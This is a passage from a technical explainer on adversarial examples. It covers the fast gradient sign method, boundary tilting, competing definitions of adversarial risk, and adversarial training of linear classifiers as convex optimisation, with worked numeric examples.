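δ = ε sign(∇ₓ loss)

In a linear classifier, this gradient always points along w or directly away from it, so the method reproduces the optimal ℓ∞ attack. On a neural network, the method relies on a guess that the slope at x holds throughout the ball, which was often good enough. With ε = 0.25, it fooled an MNIST network on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, it fooled a network for small colour photographs on 87% of images. It could also change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph, with ε equal to the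 smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

Linearity also helps to explain why networks share adversarial examples. If networks are nearly linear, any change that lines up well enough with the gradient will work, and networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. If the errors lay in tiny pockets instead, two networks would have to develop pockets in the same places. To test the linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored points. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share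 of the common mistakes, but not all of them.

Adding random noise to the training images was also a poor defence, as we would expect from the √d argument. A network trained on images with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Does dimension do the work?

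Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this argument considers the attacker's effect on the score but not the score itself. Both grow with the number of pixels if the weights and pixel values stay similar, so their ratio, which determines how small an attack can be, stays the same.

They checked this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by about 50. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of test images at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of them took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both changes amount to about 0.16 per pixel, and they looked equally strong.

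The objection holds for enlarging an image, but that is a special case. The new pixels repeat what the old ones showed, so the score grows as fast as the amount by which an attacker can change it. If the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, the score grows only as √d, and the input moves closer to the boundary relative to its own length. This happens when the classifier's weights are random. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the smallest change that flips such a classifier's decision has a length of about ‖x‖/√d, or around 1% of the image's length for an image with 10,000 values.

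Deep networks seem to become easier to fool at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, so the larger images contained real extra detail. They trained 192 networks, each at a single size, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of images. This change fell as resolution rose, even for networks with defences.

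It is still unclear why such small changes can fool image classifiers. Several well-known theorems prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they assume that the images in each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks exponentially as pixels are added, so the theorems don't apply. They left open whether the shrinkage comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

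### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, even though it has 10,000 inputs. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to the pixels on the right. To reach the boundary, an ℓ∞ attacker has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5, which turns that half grey, and people would find the resulting image ambiguous too.

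This counts against the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", but not against their more careful statement that a linear model *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin offered a different explanation for the cases where tiny changes do work. Real data hardly vary in some directions, so a classifier can put a large weight on such a direction with almost no effect on its accuracy. For example, suppose one class is at (1, 0) and the other is at (−1, 0). With weights (1, 0), both points are at distance 1 from the boundary. Changing the weights to (1, 10) leaves their scores at 1 and −1, because the second feature is always zero, but it raises the norm of w from 1 to about 10, so the distance falls to about 0.1. The boundary has tilted very close to the data, and an attacker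 can cross it by slightly changing the second feature, which never changes in real inputs.

Slight variation in that direction makes little difference. In one of their calculations, the variance along the tilted direction was a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

Overfitting can produce this tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise, a support vector machine with a suitable penalty on its weights hardly tilted. Without the penalty, it separated even the noise images in the training set and tilted by about 87 degrees. Faint, meaningless-looking changes could then fool it, much like those that fool deep networks. The same happened with the 3s and 7s. Weakening the penalty increased the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the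 average 3 to the average 7 from about 4 degrees to 83 degrees, and made the attacks, which had been easy to see, much fainter.

The scale of the features matters too. One common way of preparing data, called whitening, rescales every direction to have the same variance, which greatly magnifies the directions where the data hardly vary. A linear classifier trained on whitened digits had a test error of just 1.5%, yet changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. (Rounding errors had created some of the variation that it relied on.)

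The dual-norm formula gives the distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary, and tilting the boundary is one way that distance can become tiny while accuracy stays high. Tilting also explains why some data sets lead to fragile classifiers and others don't, which the argument from dimension alone cannot do.

The case is weaker for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that overfitting tilts their boundaries in a similar way, because the attacks look alike. This is also hard to reconcile with the finding that networks trained on different data share adversarial examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial images removes the tilt. Consistent with this, networks trained against stronger attacks in its experiments had adversarial examples that lay closer to natural images.

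### What the class averages allow

Sometimes no choice of weights can keep the boundary far from the data. Fawzi and colleagues derived a limit that holds for every linear classifier, however it was trained. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. The average distance from the data to the boundary is then the average margin divided by ‖w‖₂. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, the average margin is ½w·(μ₊ − μ₋), because the offset cancels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ℓ2 case of Hölder's, this is at most half of ‖w‖₂ times the distance between the averages. It follows that

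average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂.

A classifier reaches this limit only if w points from one class average to the other. Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt from this same direction.

The limit matters when two classes look very different but have similar averages. Fawzi and colleagues gave the example of images containing either one vertical line or one horizontal line, with the vertical ones very slightly brighter overall. The lines can be in any position, so the two averages are almost identical. A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line. It can still classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels, but a tiny change in brightness, of length 0.1 in their version, then reverses the answer. For 2-by-2-pixel images, a quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels together, could detect the line's direction, and fooling it took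 a change of length 0.71.

Real digits followed the same trend. On the 4s and 5s, the linear support vector machine had a test error of 7% and an average smallest change of 0.08. The most flexible model tested had an error of 0.5% and an average smallest change of 0.32. For comparison, the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class was 0.72.

The theorem is correct, but it would have allowed a somewhat more robust classifier for these digits. If the classifier makes errors, the limit rises by at least 2MR, where R is the error rate and M is the largest length an input can have. Here M is 1 and the training error was 4.8%, so this term alone is about 0.1, more than the measured distance of 0.08.

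Fawzi and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. This explanation is convincing for linear models, but deep networks are extremely flexible and still easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a robust classifier, but that ordinary training does nothing to make it learn one.

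### How far the formula carries to neural networks

For a neural network, the formula holds only approximately, near each input. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus g·δ. By the same reasoning as before, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise this estimate by at most ε‖g‖₁, and the fast gradient sign method achieves this maximum.

The error in this estimate depends on how sharply the loss curves. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), which uses the method to train a classifier on a language model's internal features, bounds the gap between the true maximum and the estimate by (β/2)dε² when the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. This bound grows with the dimension d, but so does ε‖g‖₁, which equals εd times the average absolute value of the gradient's entries. The relative error is therefore at most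 βε/2 divided by that average. It can be large if the budget ε is large or the loss curves sharply, but a high dimension does not in itself make it large.

Projected gradient descent handles curvature better than the one-step method. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe it as a standard alternative to that method. Like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, it takes repeated gradient steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. In the ℓ∞ version, each step moves every feature by the same small amount.

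Extra steps gain nothing over a single full step on a linear classifier, but they can help a great deal on a network. Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage relying on the one-step attack, because it works only if the slope at x predicts the network's behaviour nearby. Even the multi-step attack may miss the worst point, so it gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do.

Networks can also learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. In an experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an image network's accuracy under a ten-step attack suddenly fell from 47% to 16% during training on one-step attacks. This happened in one of three training runs that differed only in random seed. The straight-line estimate no longer predicted the worst point in the ball well. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*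 (2025) found no such collapse, at any budget tested, when training adjusted only a final linear layer added to a fixed network. When training adjusted the whole network, the collapse occurred at a large budget.

Daniely and Mehalel proved that the linear account holds for some untrained networks, namely convolutional networks (a common design for images) with random weights. With high probability, the network's output has size at most some constant A, its gradient has length at least some constant C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2A/C. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2A/C) × (2C/3) = 4A/3, which is enough to make it negative. For a linear classifier, a distance of A/C is always enough, so curvature at most doubles the distance the attacker needs. They also proved that a single gradient step can succeed,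 and that for typical inputs the change needed is of order ‖x‖/√d, as with random linear weights. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, so it does not cover the widely used ReLU.

Trained networks are harder to analyse, but they can keep a strong linear component. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) replaced a trained ReLU network with a linear approximation and identified the input patterns that mattered most to the approximation. Removing four of these patterns from the test images cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%. This is evidence of what the network relies on, but not of how close its decision boundary is to the images, because deleting whole patterns isn't the same as making a small change within a ball.

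Other recent work looks for causes inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many that overlap with it, much as small changes add up in a linear score. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap reduced robustness and that training for robustness reduced overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness reduced overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that the features networks drop during robustness training are the ones that interfere most with the rest.

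Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on linearity. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For small colour images with 3,072 values, this set had about 3,060 dimensions in a standard network, while natural images of one class had around 20. A set with that many dimensions comes close to almost every image, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more robust, though this correlation doesn't establish that high-dimensional sets cause the fragility. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than natural images do. A linear classifier is an extreme case, since it assigns every input on one side of a hyperplane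 to the same class, however little that input resembles the training data.

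## How is adversarial risk defined, and when do the definitions disagree?

The smallest successful change describes one input. Adversarial risk describes a whole population of inputs: it is the average loss when an attacker with budget ε makes the most damaging allowed change to each one. For a linear classifier with loss ℓ, the adversarial risk is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( y(w·(x + δ) + b) ) ].

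With ε = 0 this is the standard risk. The maximum sits inside the average because the attacker chooses δ separately for each input.

The empirical adversarial risk replaces the expectation with an average over n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b) ).

Adversarial training minimises this quantity on the training set. The same average over fresh test examples estimates the population version. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the current formal definition for arbitrary classifiers. This definition requires the worst loss in the ball to have a well-defined average, which an earlier theorem by Frank and Niles-Weed proves for essentially any classifier one could write down.

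With the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk becomes adversarial error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change yields a wrong prediction. The worst change to an input of a linear classifier lowers its margin by ε‖w‖_*, so

adversarial error = P( y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_* ).

Suppose the toy spam filter, with weights (3, −4), sorts ten emails with margins −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. Its standard error is 1 in 10. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1 can lower any margin by 4, so the adversarial error is 4 in 10. With the same budget, an ℓ2 attacker can lower any margin by 5 and an ℓ∞ attacker by 7, so the adversarial error is 5 in 10 and 6 in 10 respectively.

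### Standard error plus boundary error

The four emails that the filter gets wrong under the ℓ1 attack are of two kinds. It misclassifies one without any help from the attacker, and the other three are correct but too close to the hyperplane. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second share the boundary error. For a linear classifier their split reads

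P(m ≤ ε‖w‖_*) = P(m ≤ 0) + P(0 < m ≤ ε‖w‖_*),

where m is the margin. Two classifiers can have the same adversarial error for opposite reasons. One may be inaccurate but hard to push around, and the other accurate but fragile.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a classifier that gives every input the same label is more robust, by the usual measure, than a perfect one. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. The perfect classifier has a standard error of 0%, but every input is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its boundary error is zero and its adversarial error equals its standard error of 50%.

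The perfect classifier scores badly here because the attacker can move an input into a strip where the true label is different. The classifier labels the new input correctly, but the definition counts this as an error.

### What should the prediction match?

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction at the altered input x′ with. There are three candidates:

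- **The original true label.** The attack succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from the true label of x. This is the definition behind the formulas above.
- **The original prediction.** The attack succeeds if the prediction changes, whether or not it was right to begin with.
- **The true label at x′.** The attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the input it actually receives.

Diochnos and colleagues call these the corrupted-instance, prediction-change and error-region definitions. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call the first "constant in the ball" and the third "exact in the ball".

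All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every unaltered input and the true label never changes inside a ball. If only the second condition holds, the original-label and true-label definitions still agree, but the prediction-change definition can give a lower risk. For a linear classifier, the prediction-change risk is P(|w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖_*), which doesn't depend on the labels. The misclassified email with margin −2 is close enough to the hyperplane for its prediction to change. If its margin were −6, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1 couldn't change the prediction, and the prediction-change definition would count the filter as robust on an email it misclassifies.

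The definitions can disagree if the true label can change inside the ball. A classifier identical to the true rule has zero risk under the true-label definition, however large the budget, but can have a high risk under the other two. Gourdeau and colleagues give the extreme example of parity, where the label depends on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Changing any bit in the group flips the true label, so the true rule has an adversarial error of 100% when measured against itself.

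Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) proposed a stricter test in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They judge the classifier against a reference, such as human vision. A change δ to an input x counts as adversarial only if the classifier agreed with the reference on x, the reference gives x + δ the same label as x, and the classifier gives x + δ a different one. Their adversarial risk therefore leaves out ordinary mistakes and corresponds to a boundary error, and they add the standard risk separately.

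Any label-preserving attack that makes the classifier wrong also succeeds under the original-label and true-label definitions. A classifier that is robust under either of those definitions is therefore robust to label-preserving attacks, as *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) notes in its comparison of robust losses. Robustness to label-preserving attacks does not guarantee robustness under either of the other definitions.

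### One input under four tests

Suppose the true rule, sign(x₁), depends only on the first of two features, while the model, sign(x₁ + 0.5x₂), also uses the second. Both classify the input x = (0.1, 0.3) as positive. The size of the attacker's perturbation is measured in the ℓ2 norm.

The model's score is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 and its weights have length √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so the prediction flips after a change of 0.25/1.118 ≈ 0.224. That change moves the input to (−0.1, 0.2), where x₁ is negative. The true label therefore flips too, and the model's prediction is still correct.

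To fool the model without changing the true label, the attacker must keep x₁ from going negative. The nearest point that works is (0, 0), where the two boundaries meet, at a distance of √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.316. A still more restricted attacker, who must leave the true score x₁ unchanged and can change only x₂, has to lower x₂ from 0.3 to −0.2 to bring the model's score to zero, a distance of 0.5.

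The true-label definition requires the smallest perturbation. Moving x₁ from 0.1 to just below zero makes the true label negative, but the model's score is still about 0.15, so its prediction stays positive and is now wrong.

| What the attacker must achieve | Size of the change | Where the input ends up |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong prediction for the altered input | 0.1 | just past (0, 0.3) |
| a prediction that differs from the original label | 0.224 | (−0.1, 0.2) |
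| the same, without changing the true label | 0.316 | (0, 0) |
| the same, without changing the true score | 0.5 | (0.1, −0.2) |

(For the two middle rows, the attacker needs to go very slightly past a boundary if a score of zero counts as positive or negative.)

With a budget of 0.15, this input is an error under the true-label definition but not under the original-label one. The reverse can happen with the perfect rule sign(x₁), because the attacker can change its prediction but never make it wrong. Neither risk is therefore an upper bound on the other, which is why Gourdeau and colleagues call them incomparable.

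### How large the gap can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap between the definitions for monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. A monotone conjunction with k features on its list is a linear classifier that gives each of them weight 1 and has an offset of −(k − ½). The inputs were random strings of n bits, and they measured robustness as the average number of bits the attacker had to change.

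If the learned rule h lists |h| features, changing its prediction takes |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) bit changes on average. Under the true-label definition, the average number of changes needed is at most one more than the length of the shorter of the learned and true lists. Suppose the true rule lists 5 features, and the learned rule lists the same 5 and 45 irrelevant ones. A random input lacks about 25 of the 50, so an attacker needs about 25 changes to turn the learned rule's "no" into a "yes". By that measure the rule is very robust. But an attacker who only wants the rule to be wrong can add whichever of the 5 true features are missing, which takes 2.5 changes on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still answers "no" because irrelevant features on its list are missing.

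A filter with an overlong checklist fails when a change turns a message into spam but the filter's label for it stays the same. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces such checklists. It starts with every feature and drops those that the positive examples contradict.

The same paper also proves a general limit under the true-label definition. For any true rule on uniformly random strings of n bits and any classifier with an error of 1%, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits per input can raise the error to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that means changing 117. The proof bounds how many inputs lie within a given number of changes of the set that the classifier gets wrong. This number grows most slowly when the set is a ball, but even then it soon reaches half of all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues caution that the limit doesn't directly apply to images or speech, which don't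 resemble uniform random bits.

On real data, whether the definitions disagree depends mainly on whether the allowed changes can alter the true label. Suggala and colleagues express this as a margin condition, which requires an optimal classifier to keep the same prediction within ε of any input that can occur. If the condition holds, minimising the sum of the standard risk and the extra risk from attack gives the same optimal predictions under the old definition as under theirs. If no optimal classifier satisfies it, putting enough weight on the extra risk, as the old definition measures it, leads to a less accurate classifier.

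They checked this with points spread over two squares on opposite sides of the line x₁ = 0, each a distance of 1 from it. With 30% label noise, no classifier could have a standard error below 0.3. Linear classifiers trained with the old definition reached 0.3 for every ℓ∞ budget up to 1. For larger budgets, the error could rise if the adversarial term had a large weight.

Adversarial risk can still be high when label-changing attacks are excluded. In another of their examples, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at w* and −w*, and only k of the d features matter. A linear classifier has the right weights on those k features and a tiny weight of ±1/√(d − k) on each of the rest. If the clouds are far enough apart, its standard error is within 0.02 of the best possible. But an ℓ∞ attacker who moves every irrelevant feature by ε can shift the score by ε√(d − k), and ε = 2‖w*‖₂²/√(d −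 k) is enough to fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs. With many irrelevant features, this ε is very small. The true label stays the same because the attacker changes only irrelevant features.

### Attacks that preserve the true score

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) give the most detailed study of such attacks on linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. The true rule has weights w_⋆ and the model has weights ŵ, both without an offset. An attack δ must leave the true score unchanged, which means w_⋆·δ = 0, as in the last row of the table. They call such attacks "consistent", but the term "score-preserving" avoids confusion with consistent surrogate losses.

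Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed. This makes sense when labels are partly random and the true score determines only the odds of each label, because an attack that preserves the score then preserves those odds.

Vilucchio and colleagues compare three measures:

1. The robust error is the adversarial error in its usual sense, with every change in the ball allowed.
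2. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the worst score-preserving change, including those it got wrong from the start.
3. The consistent boundary error is the share that the model got right and that a score-preserving change makes wrong.

The second measure equals the standard error plus the third measure. Zhang and colleagues use the same split for a stronger attacker. The true damage from label-preserving attacks lies between the second measure and the first.

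A score-preserving attacker can't use the part of ŵ that points along w_⋆. An attack that flips the model's prediction exists if and only if

ε · D ≥ |ŵ·x|, where D = min over ν of ‖ŵ − νw_⋆‖_*.

This is the earlier distance formula with D in place of ‖ŵ‖_*. For the ℓ2 norm, D is the length of the part of ŵ perpendicular to w_⋆. In the example above, that part is (0, 0.5), so the attacker needs a budget of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For other norms, D can be smaller than the dual norm of the perpendicular part. With ŵ = (1, 1), w_⋆ = (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ attacker, the perpendicular part is (−0.2, 0.4), whose ℓ1 norm is 0.6, but D is 0.5 because the attacker's best change that keeps 2x₁ + x₂ fixed is (−ε/2, ε), which moves the model's score by ε/2. If the model points in exactly the true direction, D is zero and no budget is enough.

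If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the model's score is Gaussian too, with variance ŵᵀΣŵ. The probability that a score-preserving attack exists is therefore

2Φ( εD / √(ŵᵀΣŵ) ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the two features in the example are independent standard normal variables and ε = 0.5. A score-preserving attacker can then flip the prediction on 18% of inputs, and an unrestricted attacker on 38%.

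The two attackers are closely related. Let ρ = D/‖ŵ‖_*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the model's sensitivity is of use to the score-preserving attacker. Then

ρ · E_rob(ε) ≤ E_cns(ε) = E_rob(ρε) ≤ E_rob(ε),

where E_rob is the robust error and E_cns the consistent robust error. Vilucchio and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, meaning that y is always the sign of the true score, with both scores actually varying. The equality in the middle is less demanding. Each attacker just subtracts a fixed amount from every margin, εD or ε‖ŵ‖_*, so shrinking the budget by ρ turns one into the other whatever the distribution. The lower bound on the left is where the Gaussian assumption does its work.

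In the example, ρ is 0.5/1.118 ≈ 0.447. The model's standard error is 15%. At ε = 0.5, its consistent boundary error is 10%, its consistent robust error is 25% and its robust error is 41%. The true rule sign(x₁) has a robust error of 38% at the same ε, because 38% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the line x₁ = 0. Most of the model's robust error, which is the usual measure, would therefore remain even if the model matched the true rule.

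### High dimensions and extra features

Suppose a model has d features, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. For a fixed ε, the probability that a score-preserving attack exists tends to 1 as d grows, unless the model is perfectly aligned with the truth. Sparse models can be an exception. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore shrink ε as d grows, in proportion to 1/√d for the ℓ2 norm. A score-preserving attack of about that size flipped half the labels predicted by a model trained on as many examples as it had features.

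Additional training data helps more against this attacker than against an unrestricted one, because it brings ŵ closer to the true direction, which reduces D but not necessarily ‖ŵ‖_*. But in their model, even the best possible estimator never aligns perfectly with the true direction when the amount of data per feature is finite, so some vulnerability remains.

The model is easier to attack when the misdirected weight lies on directions in which the data vary little than when the same amount lies on directions in which they vary a lot. This is the same effect as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that here the true label is held fixed.

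To study overparameterisation, Vilucchio and colleagues considered a setting where the true rule depends on d hidden variables, which the attacker can alter. The model sees p features, which are noisy versions of those variables and, when p exceeds d, additional pure noise. Vilucchio and colleagues trained the model adversarially, with the best settings for each case, and increased p relative to the number of examples n. Over the range they plotted, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed flat or rose slightly, but the consistent robust error fell. The consistent robust error is the sum of the standard and boundary errors, so the standard error must have fallen by more than any rise in the boundary error.

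The trends reverse as p/n tends to infinity, with the consistent robust error rising and the consistent boundary error falling. They proved this for the logistic loss, noiseless labels and the ℓ2 norm. The noise features overwhelm the signal and the model's predictions approach random guessing, so the model makes more mistakes without an attack and leaves fewer correct predictions for an attacker to change.

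A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data, with 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features, reproduced the trends of the middle range. Results were less uniform on images of digits and footwear labelled by a linear classifier. The boundary error rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. A claim that larger models are more or less robust therefore means little unless it specifies the error measure and the range of sizes. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the contradictory findings about large networks. Their theory covers only networks with a fixed first layer, not ones that learn their own features.

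### Which definition suits which use?

The original-label definition is the practical choice for testing a classifier on labelled data with a small budget. It requires only the model and the label of each unaltered input, and it has an exact formula for linear classifiers. Its weakness is that it assumes labels stay the same throughout the ball. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter which suggests that for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this assumption fails for ℓ∞ budgets above 0.1, which is more than researchers typically allow. They were still unsure whether it holds exactly at the usual budgets.

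The prediction-change definition suits a deployed system, where nobody knows the right answer yet. A bank could use it to check whether a small change to an application would reverse a decision, but not whether the decision was right.

The true-label definition fits cases where the attacker may change what the input is, as when a spammer rewrites a message so heavily that it stops being an advertisement. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it in theoretical work, as does the later thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), because the true rule always has zero risk under this definition. However, someone has to know the true label of every altered input, including inputs unlike any in the data. For example, suppose the label equals either the first or the second bit, and the two bits are always equal in real inputs. No amount of data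 can reveal which bit determines the label. But changing one bit makes the two possible rules disagree, so whatever a learner chooses, its adversarial error is at least 50% under one of them.

Label-preserving attacks are the right ones to count when the budget is large enough to change labels, or when the question is whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Identifying them requires a reference judge, usually people. The score-preserving version requires the true weights, so it can be used only in theory and simulations, where it gives a cautious lower bound.

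Another option is to keep the original label but adjust the ball. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes giving each input its own radius, the largest radius within which the best possible classifier's answer stays constant. The perfect classifier in the alternating strips example would then have no adversarial error. Because the best possible classifier is unknown, one can't compute this loss directly from data, so the paper also offers an empirical substitute.

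## How is adversarial risk minimised for a linear model?

Adversarial training chooses the w and b that minimise the empirical adversarial risk. This is a min-max problem, because the attacker chooses the allowed changes that maximise the loss and the developer chooses the weights that minimise that maximum. Solving it directly takes a lot of computation, since each new choice of weights requires a search for the worst change to every training example. For a linear model, a formula gives the worst change without a search, so the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation.

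### From two problems to one

Suppose that the loss never rises as the margin rises, which is true of the 0-1, hinge and logistic losses. The change that lowers the margin m the most then raises the loss the most. The lowest margin in the ball is m − ε‖w‖_*, as before, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( m + y(w·δ) ) = ℓ( m − ε‖w‖_* ),

and the training problem becomes

minimise over w, b: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖_* ).

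The attacker's effect now appears only in the term ε‖w‖_*, which is the same for every example because it depends on the weights and not on the input. The worst change depends only on the weights and the label. Under an ℓ∞ budget it is −yε sign(w), so an attacker who applied one fixed change to all spam and the opposite change to all legitimate mail would do as much damage as one who tailored a change to each message.

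The new term looks like the norm penalties that developers often add to a training loss, but it appears inside the loss function. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training of a linear model as shifting the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay, a common norm penalty, rescales the loss.

### Why the problem is convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no false minima, so an algorithm that can't find any improvement nearby has found the best solution there is. If the loss is convex, so is adversarial training of a linear model. The proof takes three steps:

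1. Fix a change δ. The margin y(w·(x + δ) + b) is then linear in w and b, and a convex function of a linear function is convex.
2. The worst-case loss is the largest of these convex functions over all allowed δ. At a point between two choices of weights, each function lies on or below the line joining its own two end values. Those end values are no higher than the worst-case losses at the same two points, so the maximum also lies on or below its own line.
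3. The average of several convex functions is convex.

The proof holds for any set of allowed changes, because it uses neither the formula for the worst change nor the shape of the ball. It requires a model that is linear in its weights, so it fails at the first step for deep networks. It also requires a convex loss. The formula ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_*) is still correct for the 0-1 loss, which is not convex, but minimising it is computationally hard in general.

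### The hinge loss

With the hinge loss, the worst-case loss on example i is

max( 0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖_* ).

It reaches zero only when the margin is at least 1 + ε‖w‖_*, instead of the usual 1.

For an ℓ∞ attacker the dual norm is Σⱼ|wⱼ|, and a developer can find the best weights by linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Neither the "max" nor the absolute values are linear, but extra variables can stand in for them. Let ξᵢ be an upper limit on the loss of example i, and uⱼ an upper limit on |wⱼ|. The problem is then

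minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε Σⱼ uⱼ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

Minimising pushes each ξᵢ down until it equals the loss. Setting any uⱼ higher than |wⱼ| cannot lower any ξᵢ. With n examples and d features, the problem has n + 2d + 1 variables and 2n + 2d constraints. Without the dual norm, a developer could write one constraint for each corner of the ball around each example, but a 784-pixel image would then need about 10²³⁶ constraints.

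For an ℓ1 attacker, the dual norm is the largest |wⱼ|, so a single variable t with −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j replaces all the uⱼ, and the problem is still a linear program. For an ℓ2 attacker, the constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ t describes a cone and is not linear. The problem becomes a second-order cone program, which standard software also solves efficiently.

These programs come from robust optimisation, the study of how to make the best decision when uncertain data take their worst values within a given set. Suppose a constraint a·z ≤ c must hold for every a within distance ρ of an estimate ā. By Hölder's inequality, this is equivalent to the single constraint ā·z + ρ‖z‖_* ≤ c. In the early 2000s, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and their colleagues trained linear classifiers on uncertain data this way. They were concerned with imprecise measurements, whereas adversarial training assumes that the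 training data are accurate and that someone will tamper with later inputs. The mathematics is the same if the measurement errors lie in a ball.

Adversarial training is still linked to robust optimisation. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo present adversarial training as a change of loss and cite a 2009 textbook, *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, alongside work on deep networks. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos) proposes a training method for linear and nonlinear classifiers based on the margins of support vector machines.

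### The logistic loss, one step at a time

With the logistic loss, the problem is

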